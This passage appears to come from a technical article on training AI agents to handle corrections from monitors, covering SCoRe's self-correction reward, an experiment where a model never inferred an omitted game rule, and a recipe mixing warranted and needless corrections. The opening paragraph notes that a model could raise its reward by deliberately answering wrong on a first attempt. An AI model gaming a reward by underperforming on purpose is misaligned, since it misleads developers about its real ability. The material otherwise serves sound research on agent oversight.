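The reward is $1 + \alpha$ for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for leaving a wrong one wrong, and $-\alpha$ for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Spoiling a right answer therefore scores lower than failing to fix a wrong one, which is unusual among the methods here. The bonus must apply only to the second attempt, or the model could increase its reward by deliberately getting the first one wrong.

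SCoRe trains a model to review its work on request. An agent that does this well won't necessarily respond well to a false accusation or to finding its files restored to an earlier state.

### A missing rule that more examples didn't teach

Some failures are not caused by unfamiliar states. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), GPT-5.4 models wrote a program that simulates a small board game, and a planner used it to choose moves. The instructions omitted the rule that the player with more material wins if the game reaches its move limit. That rule decides about 2.5% of games between random players but about half of games between competent ones.

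In the DAgger version of the experiment, the planner played with the faulty program, the true game labelled the positions it reached, and the model rewrote the program using all the examples gathered so far. Over three rounds, the number of examples that revealed the rule grew to 11, but the model never wrote the rule into the program. It also failed when given 54 such examples from real play and 12 chances to revise. When Aguilar Martín stated the rule in the instructions, the model got it right at once, and the planner won 53% of its games instead of 28%.

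Each condition was run only once, with 30 or 40 games, so the win rates are rough, but the failure to learn the rule was consistent. In a separate test, two sizes of model wrote 120 programs without being given the rule, and none of the programs included it. The experiment didn't update any model's weights, and training on many more examples might have worked, so it supports only a narrow lesson about corrections. If an agent keeps failing because it doesn't know something, such as a customer's refund policy, it is quicker and safer to write the policy into its instructions than to hope it infers the policy from corrected runs.

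Any learner may also miss rare situations because they never come up in its training runs. If a situation occurs in a share $q$ of runs, the chance that $n$ independent runs never include it is $(1-q)^n$. With $q = 2.5\%$ and 40 runs, that chance is 36%. A training set of corrections can easily miss the kind that matters most, so developers should add such cases deliberately.

### A recipe for training and testing

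The following recipe combines the parts that worked and adds corrections that the agent should not act on, a precaution that most of the language-model studies left out. No published experiment has tested the recipe as a whole.

The precaution matters because an agent learns how far to trust corrections from the mix of warranted and unwarranted ones in its training. If every correction in training follows a real mistake, the best policy is to change course every time. Suppose 30% of runs in actual use are faulty, and the monitor warns about 80% of those but also about 40% of the sound ones. Out of every 100 runs, 24 would get a deserved warning and 28 a needless one, so an agent that obeyed every warning would be wrong to do so more than half the time.

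Training should therefore cover four situations:

| State of the run | What the agent receives | What it should learn to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Nothing | Carry on |
| Sound | A needless warning or a false claim | Check the claim, then carry on |
| Faulty | A correct message or repair | Fix what depends on the mistake, then carry on |
| Faulty | Nothing | Notice the mistake and repair it |

1. **Collect runs from the current student and save states along the way.** Apply the corrections that people or monitors will really use, with the same wording and timing. Add rare but important cases by hand, and put any missing facts in the instructions.
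2. **Have a teacher continue from each state to the end.** Give it evidence that the student lacks at that point, such as test results, only to check its advice. If the advice depends on that evidence, the student must be able to obtain it too. Keep continuations that pass the tests, and remove those that loop. After a needless correction, also check that the sound work survived.
3. **Let the teacher approve good plans as well as replace bad ones.** In Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues' *ASKDAGGER* (2025), a robot that is unsure shows its plan to a teacher, and approved plans become training examples. The system also asks about a few plans at random. For an agent, such approvals would be a cheap source of examples of staying on course.
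4. **Train on the teacher's turns only.** Mask the student's turns and the text of the correction, so that the model reads them without learning to write them. Mix in complete expert runs. An even split worked well for Lauffer and colleagues' larger student, but the best proportion will depend on the agent.
5. **Collect new runs from the retrained student and repeat.** Reinforcement learning can follow, with a reward for finishing the task in all four situations and a penalty for spoiling sound work.
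6. **Compare the old and new students on fresh tasks.** Measure unaided success first. Then branch from saved states, with and without corrections, to get recovery and disruption rates for each student. Include a monitor and a style of message that neither student has met, because good results with the familiar ones may show only that the student has memorised them.

The last comparison can reverse the conclusion about whether training helped. In a hypothetical case, 20% of the runs that a monitor corrects would otherwise fail. Before training, correction recovers 30% of those runs and disrupts 5% of the rest, for a net gain of 2 percentage points. Training only on deserved corrections raises recovery to 60% but also raises disruption to 25%. The agent now recovers from twice as many failures, but the monitor's corrections lower its success rate on these runs by 8 percentage points.
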